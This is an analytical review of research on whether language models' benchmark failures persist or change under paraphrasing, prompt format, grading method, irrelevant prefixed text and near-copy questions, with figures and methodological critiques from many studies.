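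Among the Qwen3 models, the GSM8K repeat rate falls from about 0.72 for the smallest to 0.59 for the largest. Zhong and colleagues' retrained BERT models showed a similar decline with size. Faulty paraphrases could explain some of the Qwen3 decline, because they add failures that don't recur, and these make up a larger share of the total in a model that makes few other errors.

These repeat rates don't isolate the effect of wording, because the researchers collected only one answer per wording and server noise probably caused some of the flips. The 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to current models.

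Faghih and colleagues interpret a correct answer to any rewording as evidence that the model has the knowledge but can't always retrieve it. They argue that a model is very unlikely to guess a free-form answer by chance, which is reasonable for an obscure name or date. But a correct answer doesn't show that the rewording helped, since repeating the original question might also have produced one.

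One way to use this hidden knowledge is to tell models to paraphrase a question before answering it. On part of SimpleQA, this led six of seven models to give more correct answers, but some of the gain came with many more wrong answers. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2 to 12.3 percent while its wrong answers rose from 39.5 to 68.2 percent, because it declined far fewer questions. GPT-4.1's correct answers rose by 2.4 points with almost no increase in wrong answers, and GPT-4o's correct answers fell by 2.5 points.

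Reasoning at length before answering lowered the mismatch rate on average, but not in every case. It cut Qwen3-8B's rate on TruthfulQA from 15.7 to 8.0 percent but raised Qwen3-32B's rate on SimpleQA from 15.0 to 20.5 percent.

### One answer to six wordings

Multiple-choice tests leave less room for answers to vary. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on about 53,000 questions from six such tests. Each question appeared in its original wording and in five paraphrases by GPT-4o mini, with the answer options and their order unchanged. The researchers counted the option with the highest probability as the model's answer.

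On average, a model chose the same option for all six wordings on about 70 to 85 percent of questions, depending on the test. It chose three different options on 2 to 5 percent, and four on less than 1 percent. Some changes were from one wrong option to another, so on average at most 15 to 30 percent of questions changed between right and wrong.

Consistency and accuracy were positively correlated among models above 15 billion parameters (0.79) but negatively correlated among smaller ones (−0.51), where the more consistent models tended to be less accurate. Lunardi and colleagues suggest that weak models repeat an answer because they understand little of the question, but say that this doesn't explain why the models that repeat their answers most are wrong so often.

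Four of the weakest models, from three different developers, may each be choosing the same option number every time. That would explain why all four have the same scores on the six tests, rounded to the nearest percentage point: 22, 25, 23, 27, 22 and 25 percent. A model that does this fails whenever the correct answer is in another position. Its failure set would be completely stable under rewording, but could not be used to tell which questions are hard.

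Most models did worse on the paraphrases than on the original questions. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 did. Lunardi and colleagues suspect that some models saw the original questions in training. They point out that older tests tended to show the drop in more models, but with only six tests, this trend was not statistically significant. Memorization also can't explain the many cases Faghih and colleagues found where a model failed the original wording and succeeded on a paraphrase.

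### Persistent errors and errors that come and go

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, argue that an error's harm depends on whether it persists across prompts. A model that repeats the same false statement to everyone spreads misinformation, while one whose answer changes with the prompt confuses people and lets them pick the answer they prefer. The researchers call it prompt multiplicity when several prompts produce conflicting answers to individual questions, and they focus mainly on prompts with similar overall accuracy.

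They measure it in two ways. Ambiguity is the share of questions on which at least two prompts lead to different choices. Self-consistency is the chance that two randomly drawn prompts lead to the same choice on a given question. If a question's self-consistency is at least 0.8, they call the answer either a prompt-agnostic error or a prompt-agnostic fact. They class everything below 0.8 as randomness, even if the answer to the benchmark's usual prompt was correct.

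With ten prompts, nine matching choices give a self-consistency of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, which passes, while eight give at most 0.68, which is too low. Passing therefore requires at least nine matching choices out of ten, the same standard that Pinhanez and colleagues applied to repeated answers.

The study covers 16 open models, none newer than Llama 3, on eight benchmarks. Of the three main benchmarks, only Wiki-FACTOR involves rewording. The model chooses the true continuation of a Wikipedia passage, and the researchers paraphrased each passage ten times. Ambiguity ranged from 37 to 48 percent across the models, although a model's accuracy typically varied by only about one point between sets of paraphrases.

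The researchers used the other two main benchmarks to test changes of layout. For TruthfulQA, they shuffled the solved examples in front of the question, and ambiguity was 14 to 23 percent. For Med-HALT, a set of medical exam questions, they shuffled the answer options, and ambiguity was 31 to 70 percent. Llama-2-13B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct both scored about 35 percent on Med-HALT, but their ambiguity was 61 and 31 percent respectively.

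Most errors on TruthfulQA persisted across prompts. Errors that changed with the prompt were much more common on Med-HALT, and Wiki-FACTOR fell in between. Models scored roughly 25 to 30 percent on TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, but they consistently answered only 15 to 20 percent of the questions correctly.

The examples all come from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which persistently named Rosa Parks as the first person to refuse to give up a bus seat to a white passenger during the US civil rights movement, although Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier. The model also persistently answered a question about giving a mouse a cookie with the plot of a well-known children's book. Its random errors on Med-HALT were mostly numerical. For example, when asked for the minimum number of lobes needed to form a permanent tooth, it chose one, two, three or four, depending on the order of the options.

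Some persistent errors are due more to flaws in the test than to the model. One Med-HALT question asks for a diagnosis from a picture of a rash, but the data set doesn't include the picture. Such failures, like those on the mislabeled questions in McCoy and colleagues' study, will recur however the question is worded.

The category of randomness also includes some questions that the model got wrong every time. On a question about which structures an injury is most likely to affect, the model gave three different answers, all wrong. Ganesh and colleagues class this as randomness because the answer changed. Their categories suit the study of misinformation, where it matters which falsehood a model repeats. They are less suited to predicting whether a model will fail, because the share of prompt-agnostic errors understates how many failures recur.

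Ganesh and colleagues also tested four scores meant to detect false answers, such as the model's uncertainty about its choice. The average score differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of the 12 combinations of score and main benchmark, but between correct and incorrect answers in only 6. A warning based on such a score is therefore more likely to catch an unstable answer than a persistent error.

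Looking up information can make a model more accurate but also more sensitive to wording. When the researchers let models retrieve Wikipedia articles, consistently correct answers became more common, but many persistent errors turned into random ones. The search program matched words, so different paraphrases could bring up different articles. In one case, the model had consistently given the wrong year for a bar owner's retirement. With retrieval, it gave the right year only when the paraphrase brought up the article containing it, and self-consistency fell from 0.82 to 0.45.

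### Questions failed in every wording

A question that a model fails in every wording may be a bad question. Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025), in *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, used this idea to look for ambiguous questions. They gave seven models sentences from the conclusions of medical papers, along with five paraphrases of each sentence. The models had to classify each sentence as stating a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship.

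The researchers flagged a question if more than 70 percent of a model's answers to its wordings agreed and fewer than 30 percent were correct. They flagged 60 to 75 percent of questions, depending on the model, and concluded that these questions are probably ambiguous. Many of the misclassified sentences contained hedges such as "may influence" or had several clauses.

The models' general weakness is a more likely explanation. Their accuracy ranged from 17.5 to 32.8 percent, and guessing would give 25 percent. A model that labeled every sentence a correlation would be consistently wrong on about 66 percent of the questions, which is within the range observed for consistent errors. A BERT classifier trained on the human labels also reproduced them with an F1 score of 0.97 (1 is perfect), which would be hard if most of the sentences were ambiguous.

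Another of their results fits poorly with consistent wrong answers. For six of the seven models, the probabilities the model gave the options under one wording correlated only weakly with those it gave under another (below 0.2 on average). For most sentences, these models seem not to have favored any option consistently, so the finding provides little evidence about persistent failures in a model that can do the task.

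The study does test for memorization. About half of the sentences came from a text collection that most of the models had trained on, and the rest came from papers published after their training. Accuracy was almost the same on both, and no higher on original sentences than on paraphrases. A preference for familiar wording therefore doesn't explain these failures, though the models' accuracy was so close to chance that it had little room to fall.

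### Does a paraphrase ask the same question?

All of these results depend on whether the paraphrases keep the original meaning and the correct answer. If a paraphrase drops a number from a word problem, a model that gives a different answer may be reading the new wording correctly.

Faghih and colleagues checked this more thoroughly than the others. Five people judged about 1,250 pairs of questions and agreed with the automatic check on 98.0 percent of pairs for TruthfulQA, 96.9 percent for SimpleQA, 94.6 percent for MATH-500 and 92.4 percent for GSM8K.

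These rates of agreement are high, but the remaining 7.6 percent on GSM8K is larger than most of the effects measured there. Every model's average accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3 to 6 points under rewording, while the majority result changed much less. For GPT-4.1, the average fell by 4.3 points and the majority result by 0.4. A few faulty paraphrases would produce this pattern, because they would lower every model's average but rarely outnumber the sound versions of a question.

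The researchers then repeated the GSM8K analysis with only the paraphrases that both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 accepted, which raised agreement with the human judges to about 97.7 percent. They report that their conclusions stayed the same, which is true for the weaker models. Llama-3-8B's mismatch rate, for example, fell only from 13.7 to 13.1 percent. But GPT-4.1's rate fell from 3.09 to 1.98 percent and GPT-4.1-mini's from 2.66 to 1.35 percent, so faulty paraphrases may have caused a third to a half of these two models' apparent instability.

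The checks in the other studies are weaker. Lunardi and colleagues found that models gave more distinct answers as paraphrases were added, from either end of the list, and took this as a sign that the paraphrases kept their meaning. But adding a paraphrase, even a faulty one, can never reduce the number of distinct answers. The study also found the same average accuracy, 54 percent, on the first and last paraphrase, which shows only that the two were about equally good. It leaves manual checks to future work. Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether their Wikipedia paraphrases kept the original meaning.

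*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to replace words in MMLU questions and answer options with synonyms, with instructions to keep technical terms. But in a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the model changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs", the name of Maslow's theory, to "Ladder of necessities", so the question no longer tests quite the same knowledge.

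Across 23 models, replacing words with synonyms lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of 7.72 points, while changing sentence structure lowered it by only 1.64. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface vocabulary than on grammar. Synonyms that damaged the questions could explain much of the difference. Larger models lost more on MMLU, as one would expect if the synonyms had spoiled questions that only a capable model could answer. On SQuAD, a reading test in which the researchers left the answer text untouched, synonyms lowered the main partial-credit score by about 3.4 points, and larger models tended to lose less.

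A paraphrase can also keep a question's meaning but make it harder, for instance by using a rare word or a convoluted sentence. The human judges in Faghih and colleagues' study decided whether two versions had the same meaning, but didn't rate their difficulty. Added difficulty is a smaller problem for users than a change of meaning, because people do sometimes write convoluted questions. But it suggests that users may get better results from a plainer wording than from one that is just different.

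### Paraphrases chosen to cause errors

More recent models still go from right to wrong answers when someone searches for a wording that makes them fail. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to write paraphrases and rewarded them when a paraphrase kept the meaning but led another model to a wrong answer. They then gave each tested model paraphrases of questions it had originally answered correctly.

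With the larger of the two paraphrase writers, a single paraphrase caused GPT-5 to fail on 9.9 percent of the questions it had answered correctly in SimpleQuestions, a set of simple factual questions, and at least one of five paraphrases caused it to fail on 26.0 percent. On TruthfulQA, the figures were 6.2 and 14.6 percent. Older and smaller models failed far more often. For Qwen2.5-3B, the SimpleQuestions figures were 40.1 and 86.7 percent.

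These rates are for deliberately difficult wordings, so ordinary rephrasing should cause fewer errors. Some of the paraphrases may also have changed the question. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, judged whether the meaning stayed the same, and the training rewarded any change of meaning that this judge missed. The rates also include answers that would have changed if the researchers had asked the original question again. Because Yu and colleagues started only from correct answers, their results don't show how often GPT-5's failures persist after rewording.

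## Changing the format, the scoring or the text around the question

A paraphrase may change a question's meaning. Changing only the layout of a prompt avoids most of that risk because the question keeps its exact words. Researchers have varied the punctuation, the order and labels of the answer options, the solved examples before a question, and unrelated text in front of it. But a new layout can change the form of a model's answer, and a grading program may then mark a correct answer as wrong.

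### Accuracy swings from punctuation and spacing

The best-known evidence that layout matters comes from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They wrote rules that generate equivalent formats for a prompt by varying its capitalization, separators and spacing. They tested the LLaMA-2 models, two versions of Falcon-7B and GPT-3.5 on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks with few-shot prompts, which put solved examples before the question.

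With ten random formats per task, the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst format was 7.5 points, but one gap for LLaMA-2-13B reached 76 points. When LLaMA-2-7B had to sort passages into four kinds of stereotype, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised its accuracy from 4.3 to 82.6 percent. Guessing would give about 25 percent, so the format with colons probably pushed the model toward a wrong label. Larger models were also affected. With 320 formats, the largest gap was 87.6 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 56.2 points for GPT-3.5, although GPT-3.5's median gap was only 6.4 points.

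A swing of 76 points means that at least 76 of every 100 questions changed between right and wrong, but a swing of 7.5 points could involve few changes or many.

These figures depend partly on the scoring. For the open models, Sclar and colleagues mostly took the permitted answer with the highest probability as the model's choice. For GPT-3.5, whose full probabilities they couldn't see, they checked whether the output began with the expected answer. When they scored the same small edits both ways, 24 percent of the edits changed accuracy by at least five points using the start of the output, compared with 11 percent using probabilities.

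Stronger models can also be sensitive to the solved examples. *Instance-level Randomization* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 with eight different sets of examples and found gaps of 7 to 12 points between the best and worst runs. It reports that every gap is statistically significant, but comparing only the best and worst of eight runs makes chance differences more likely to look significant. Three of the six gaps only narrowly passed the usual threshold, though the two 12-point gaps are more convincing.

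Both studies found that a format or set of examples that suits one model often doesn't suit another, so users can't assume a prompt will work as well when they switch models.

### Agreement on single questions

*SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025), a study from the chipmaker NVIDIA, measured how often a model's answer to the same question stays the same. Its question sets included MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions with up to ten options each. The first test used ten prompts, some of which asked for step-by-step reasoning. The second kept the prompt fixed and moved the correct option to each position in turn. The third left the prompt and options unchanged and sampled five answers at a temperature of 0.7.

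The last three columns give the share of pairs of answers to a question that matched.

| Model | Average accuracy across prompts | Different prompts | Options reordered | Same prompt, sampled again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 405B | 72.8% | 79.8% | 83.1% | 83.3% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 65.7% | 72.0% | 76.6% | 74.8% |
| Mistral Large 123B | 63.6% | 70.2% | 79.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen-2 72B | 62.1% | 72.2% | 76.2% | 86.9% |
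| Llama-3.1 8B | 44.4% | 47.9% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| Qwen-2 7B | 41.3% | 49.1% | 65.9% | 92.5% |

For Llama-3.1 70B, changing the prompt caused only slightly more disagreement than sampling again from the same prompt. Qwen-2 7B, however, repeated its answers 92.5 percent of the time when the prompt stayed the same, but only 49.1 percent when it changed. Someone who tested this model only by repeating the same prompt would greatly overestimate how stable its failures are.

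Some mismatches are changes from one wrong option to another, so the table gives only a lower limit on the repeat rate. Llama-3.1 405B was wrong 27.2 percent of the time across prompts, and at most 20.2 percent of pairs differed in correctness, so at least about 63 percent of its failures under one prompt recurred under another. For Qwen-2 7B, the limit is no higher than chance, so the data don't show whether its failures recur more often than that.

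One of the ten prompts lowered every model's accuracy. It asked for only a single letter but also for a concluding sentence beginning "The best answer is". Asking for a single letter may have discouraged useful reasoning. The scoring program also looked for the concluding sentence, so it could have rejected replies that gave only a letter, as instructed. Nalbandyan and colleagues say they left this prompt out of further analysis, but the accuracy ranges published alongside the agreement rates seem to include it. Agreement across the other nine prompts was probably somewhat higher than the rates in the table.

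### Right answers marked wrong

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from grading methods of this kind. With sampling turned off, they tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. The templates varied the instructions, the option labels and the requested answer format.

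Likelihood scoring, a common way to grade multiple-choice tests, compares the probabilities a model gives to the options instead of having it write an answer. This can go wrong if the template asks for a reply such as "I have chosen option B", because the model may then give nearly all the probability for the first word to "I". If the program compares A, B, C and D at that point, it ranks them by tiny leftover probabilities, and the highest-ranked letter may not be the option the model would have named.

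Scoring by matching text can deny full credit to a correct answer. In NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the usual scoring program gives "Fifty years" only half credit when the official answer is "50 years". *The Format Tax* (2026) describes a similar problem in mathematics, where one response ended with the correct answer, 1, but the program took −2 from earlier in the response as the final answer. Such mistakes were common when models had to answer in a structured format such as Markdown, and they made these formats look more harmful to accuracy than they were.

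Hua and colleagues instead had Gemini 2.0 Flash compare each written response with the official answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2 scored between 25 and 90 percent under likelihood scoring, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With Gemini as the grader, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for these grades, which is impossible with a standard deviation that small over 12 templates. A range of 1.7 points would fit.) For the four open models tested, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, so the models' ranking changed little from one template to another.

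A carefully written program can score answers just as well. For MATH, a set of competition problems, the rank correlation was already 0.96 with software that recognizes equivalent formulas. Better grading also made older models' scores vary less. Llama-2-7B's standard deviation fell from 14.1 to 1.8 points, which suggests that scoring contributed to some of the early reports of extreme sensitivity. But Hua and colleagues tested the chat version on other tasks, so their result doesn't show how much of the 76-point swing came from scoring.

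### What remains after better grading

Hua and colleagues' data still contain many changes on individual questions. Three people graded the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. On average, 73 percent of questions had the same result every time, and the rest changed between right and wrong at least once. The share with the same result was 88 percent for SimpleQA, but only 52 percent for the difficult science questions in GPQA. The researchers nevertheless cite these figures as evidence that templates hardly matter.

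As with paraphrases, a question counts as mixed if even one of the 12 results differs from the rest. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, 14 percent of questions were mixed, but two randomly chosen templates gave different results on only about 4 percent. The researchers also report Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and here works like the intraclass correlation. It ranged from 0.67 on GPQA to 0.79 on SimpleQA. The repeat rate can't be lower than kappa, so on each benchmark at least two-thirds of the failures under one template recurred under another.

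A grading model could add its own instability. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests how rewording graders' instructions affects their grades, recommends measuring a grader's stability rather than assuming it. On ARC-Challenge, Hua and colleagues got nearly the same scores with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Gemini's grades also closely matched human grades on most benchmarks, but less so on NarrativeQA, where people often disagreed with one another.

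Some large format effects clearly come from the model. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a yes-or-no task in which GPT-5.4 judged whether a contract clause contains a promise not to sue. With the benchmark's usual few-shot prompt, it answered yes in 304 of 308 cases. On a subset of 154 clauses, it got 83 right with this prompt and 143 right without the solved examples. Failures fell from 71 to 11, so at least 60 of the original 71 disappeared. Repeating the few-shot prompt would probably have produced nearly the same 71 failures each time, because the model answered yes to almost everything.

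A preference for one answer position can have a similar effect. In *DOVE*, Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025) gave small open models more than 6,500 versions of each question. One model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, ranged from 1 to 99 percent. In some versions the correct option always came first, so a model that nearly always chose the same position could produce both extremes. Even so, each model had some questions it got wrong in every version and others it always got right.

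*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) argues that these problems fade once a model masters a task. The researchers tested nine open models under 24 configurations, which varied the wording, solved examples, temperature and stray characters. On IMDB, where models judge whether film reviews are positive, accuracy was 95 to 97 percent, and models gave the same answer in all 24 configurations on 81 to 94 percent of reviews. Across all the tests, accuracy accounted for 92.4 percent of the variation in this kind of agreement.

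High agreement is useful to someone deciding whether to deploy a model, but most of it is agreement on correct answers. Suppose a model makes four errors per 100 reviews and answers 88 reviews the same way in every configuration. Its repeat rate could be high or low with the same accuracy and agreement. If it always misses the same three reviews and makes its fourth error among the 12 inconsistent ones, the repeat rate is about 0.77. If it makes all four errors among the 12, the rate is about 0.33.

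### Ten thousand tokens of meaningless words

Models rarely receive a question on its own. A chatbot's input includes the earlier conversation, and an agent's may include long files that precede the relevant line. To isolate the effect of irrelevant text, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026, *The Illusion of Robustness*) put blocks of random letter strings before benchmark questions. The strings were three to eight letters long, such as "pufozu" and "wzkco", and each block contained about 10,000 tokens.

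The researchers tested eight models on up to 500 questions each from MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SimpleQA and *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very difficult questions. At temperature 1, each model answered every question 20 times without extra text and 20 times with it, twice after each of ten blocks of pseudo-words. GPT-5.4-mini graded each response by identifying its final answer, so the strict text matching that Hua and colleagues criticize can't explain the results. Reasoning was off where possible and otherwise at its lowest setting.

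For each question, Zhang and colleagues measured how much adding extra text changed the success rate. They define instability as the average size of these changes, whether up or down. They also averaged the drops for the tenth of questions where the success rate fell most.

Both measures have a noise floor. Even if the pseudo-words had no effect, some questions would get unlucky draws, and those questions would make up the worst-hit tenth. To estimate the floor, the researchers drew random groups using only the answers given without extra text. They treated one group as the baseline and the others as answers given after pseudo-words, then calculated both measures. They repeated this 1,000 times and subtracted the average results from the observed ones. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, subtracting the noise floor of 2.1 points reduced instability from 6.7 to 4.6 points. The same correction reduced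 the loss in the worst-hit tenth from 36.8 to 26.2 points.

The table gives some of the corrected results, in percentage points except for accuracy.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy without extra text | Average change | Instability | Average loss in worst-hit tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.5, GPQA | 63.8% | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
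| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, SimpleQA | 41.8% | −5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 |

GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks, yet some questions became noticeably harder and others easier. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest instability, 13.6 points, but it is a weaker example of hidden change because most of its changes were improvements and its accuracy rose by 8.5 points. Mistral Large 3 had the largest loss, 53.2 points, but this is an average over only 19 of the 190 GPQA questions tested.

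A second check supports the noise correction and shows that these changes are not only sampling noise. The researchers used half the answers to select the worst-hit tenth and the other half to measure its loss, so that bad luck in the first half couldn't inflate the result. The losses were slightly larger than in the table, at 29.0 points for GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro and 61.7 for Mistral Large 3 on GPQA.

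GPT-5.5 nevertheless kept failing most of the same questions. In a typical run of 500 MMLU-Pro questions without extra text, it failed about 99. The average change and the instability imply that the pseudo-words removed about seven expected failures and added about five. This calculation leaves out the ordinary variation between runs. It also averages over the ten blocks of text, so opposite effects of different blocks on the same question partly cancel.

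A small slip can make an answer wrong. Asked to compute 22 / 2 + 9, GPT-5.4 correctly divided 22 by 2 in both conditions. In one response without extra text, it first chose "19", then worked out the sum and corrected itself to 20. In a response after the pseudo-words, it added 11 and 9 to get 19. Calculation errors made up 62 percent of the new errors classified for this model on MMLU-Pro. On SimpleQA, nearly all the new errors were false facts.

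### Which questions change

Pseudo-words usually make different questions harder for different models. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes in difficulty was 0.00. The Jaccard overlap between their worst-hit tenths of questions was 0.09, compared with 0.05 by chance. At that level, two sets of 50 questions would share about eight instead of five. These figures measure only the changes, so two models can still fail many of the same prompts before pseudo-words are added.

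Noise can hide a correlation between models, so Zhang and colleagues checked whether each model's changes were repeatable. They randomly split each model's answers into two halves and calculated the changes in each half. The correlation between halves averaged 0.73 on MMLU-Pro and was lower on the other benchmarks, down to 0.50 on *Humanity's Last Exam*. If two models' true changes on MMLU-Pro had a correlation of 0.30, the observed correlation should still have been at least 0.22. Each model therefore has its own fairly stable set of sensitive questions, which a user can't find by testing a different model.

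The researchers also looked for ways to identify these questions in advance, using GPT-5.4's answers to all 1,690 questions. Three other models judged whether each question was ambiguous, but their judgments predicted neither the size nor the direction of a change. GPT-5.4's own uncertainty, measured by how evenly its original 20 answers were divided between right and wrong, was a better predictor of the size of a change but did not predict its direction. The correlation between uncertainty and size was initially 0.66, inflated by using the same answers in both measurements. It fell to 0.21 when the researchers used separate answers for each.

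A correlation of 0.21 is modest, though noise in the data would have limited even a perfect relation to about 0.43. It could help someone choose which questions to retest after adding text to a prompt, but it would be a poor basis for deciding that the rest are safe.

Zhang and colleagues also tried random tokens and more natural text, including web pages and a conversation in which GPT-5.4 had already answered 20 other questions from the same benchmark. The more natural text had similar effects. The conversation produced the most instability, which matters to anyone who asks a chatbot many questions in one session. The different kinds of text affected partly overlapping sets of questions, with an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA.

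### Longer text, more reasoning and further training

Ten tokens of pseudo-words were enough to change some results. For GPT-5.4, the losses in the worst-hit tenth kept growing as the text increased to 10,000 tokens, while for GPT-5.5 they leveled off after 100. The affected questions also changed with length. GPT-5.4's changes after 10 tokens correlated at 0.59 with its changes after 100 tokens, but at only 0.08 with those after 10,000. A test with a short irrelevant passage would therefore poorly predict which questions the same model will fail when they come at the end of a long document.

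Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from none to low sharply reduced both instability and the worst losses, and nearly closed the gap with GPT-5.5. Going from medium to high did not further reduce the worst losses for either model. At high effort, GPT-5.4 made few calculation errors, but it still sometimes answered a different question from the one asked or applied the wrong rule. The main results mostly come from models with reasoning off, so they probably overstate the effect for people who leave it on.

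GPT-4.1 has no reasoning setting, but asking it to think step by step reduced its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points, and the loss in its worst-hit tenth from 19.7 to 6.4. The improvement was smaller on SimpleQA, where a model can't work out a fact it doesn't know by reasoning longer. The worst losses there fell from 11.8 to 7.6 points.

More training did not reliably make models more stable. Zhang and colleagues compared open models before and after post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. For Gemma 4 12B on MMLU, post-training raised accuracy from 58.5 to 78.5 percent, but the loss in the worst-hit tenth also grew, from 24.5 to 40.7 points. The changes in the two versions of a Gemma model had a correlation of only 0.01, so a developer would have to look for the sensitive questions again after an update.

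## Easy questions and their near copies: Humanity's First Exam

Someone who sees a model miscount the mugs in one picture may well distrust it with the next. Whether they should depends on how often a model that fails a question also fails its near copies, which are questions with the same logic but different details. In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues tested this with Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind benchmark of 544 questions that most people find easy.

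The questions form 136 families of four. One family uses pictures of words whose letters have different colors. The original question asks for the color of the second letter in every word. Its near copies use new pictures and ask about the third letter of each word in a neon sign, every vowel in a phrase, or the second consonant of every word on a whiteboard. The four correct answers all differ, so these are not paraphrases. Other families involve counting objects, following arrows, sorting lists or obeying strict instructions. Of the 136 families, 79 use images.

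Humanity's First Exam tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, asking each model every question six times, without tools and with the providers' default sampling settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared each response with the official answer. Another model audited the responses marked wrong and judged only about 3 percent of them possibly acceptable.

Humanity's First Exam kept an original question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts, and a near copy only if at least one of up to seven models did. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how often models fail ordinary easy questions. With seven models, a near copy got 28 attempts, so one that every model fails 5 percent of the time would be kept about three times in four. The benchmark probably mixes questions that are hard for many models with questions that one model happened to get wrong once. Sixteen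 of the 18 tested models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions.

### How the family score works

The strictest score, family pass^4, is the chance that a model gives 16 correct answers in a row, four to each question in a family. Kelly and colleagues calculate it by multiplying the pass^4 scores of the four questions. If a model always answers three of them correctly and gets the fourth right on five of six attempts, its family score is 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.33, or 33 percent, so one error in 24 answers lowers the score by two-thirds. Three errors on the same question reduce it to zero, because any four of those six answers would include a wrong one.

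Small differences in single-attempt accuracy therefore become large differences in the family score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts, but 29.4 points behind on the family score. Refusals also count as failures, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6 percent of attempts, which lowered its family score by 4.4 points.

### Asking the same question again

The table shows results for unchanged questions. The repeat rates are calculated from the published scores, and all but the first are approximate.

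| Model and reasoning effort | Right on one attempt | Right at least once in four | Right all four times | Repeat rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, highest | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 0.96 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low | 94.9% | 97.9% | 90.7% | 0.6 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, high | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 0.7 |

At its highest effort, GPT-6.2 Astra gave 73 wrong answers out of 3,264. Only one pattern fits all its published scores, in which it failed 11 questions on all six attempts, one on five attempts, and two once each. Its failure set is therefore almost the same on every attempt, and a user who asked one of these 11 questions again would almost certainly get another wrong answer.

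Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is less predictable. In four attempts at each question, it would get about 53 percent of questions right every time, about 16 percent wrong every time, and the other 31 percent right on some attempts and wrong on others. It has many more persistent failures than GPT-6.2 Astra, but after a wrong answer it is more likely than Astra to get the question right on the next attempt.

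Extra reasoning removed most of GPT-6.2 Astra's occasional failures but left about as many persistent ones, so persistent failures made up a larger share of those that remained. At low effort, the model was just as likely to be right at least once in four attempts, but less likely to be right all four times. The family score rose most on mathematical and rule-following tasks, from 57.2 to 98.3 percent with more reasoning. On vision tasks it rose from 83.7 to 90.2 percent. Not all models benefit in this way, and Gemini 4 Neon was about equally reliable at both settings.

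Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the family score came from questions a model failed on all six attempts, and the other half from questions it failed on one to five. The second group includes questions failed five times out of six, and a single failure counts heavily in the family score, so this split doesn't mean that half of all failures are occasional.

### How much a failure says about a near copy

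If a model lacked a skill that a whole family requires, it would tend to fail all four of the family's questions. Gemini 4 Carbon's average pass^4 on single questions was 93.8 percent. If its failures were independent, its family score would be 0.938⁴, or 77.4 percent. If it always failed whole families together, the score would be 93.8 percent. The observed score was 80.5 percent, less than a fifth of the way from the first figure to the second.

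Among the 12 best models, the family score was 1.9 to 7.8 points higher than it would be if failures were independent. The intraclass correlation within families was between 0.09 and 0.20. Kelly and colleagues therefore conclude that one failure only weakly predicts another.

A weak correlation can still mean a large increase in risk. If the correlation holds between single answers, the formula given earlier for the intraclass correlation implies that a model that fails 5 percent of all questions has a 14 to 24 percent chance of failing a near copy of a question it failed. That is about three to five times its average risk, although the model will still usually get the near copy right. GPT-6.2 Astra's scores fit this pattern. Its family score implies that the 12 questions it failed at least five times belong to nine families. A randomly chosen near copy of one of these 12 questions has at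 least a one in six chance of also being among the 12, compared with about one in 50 for a random question from the whole test.

For each of the 12 best models, 61 to 85 percent of the families with any errors had them on only one question. This is weaker evidence than the correlation, because rare failures would produce the same pattern by chance. If a model made at least one error on 10 percent of questions, independently of one another, 85 percent of the families with any errors would have them on only one question.

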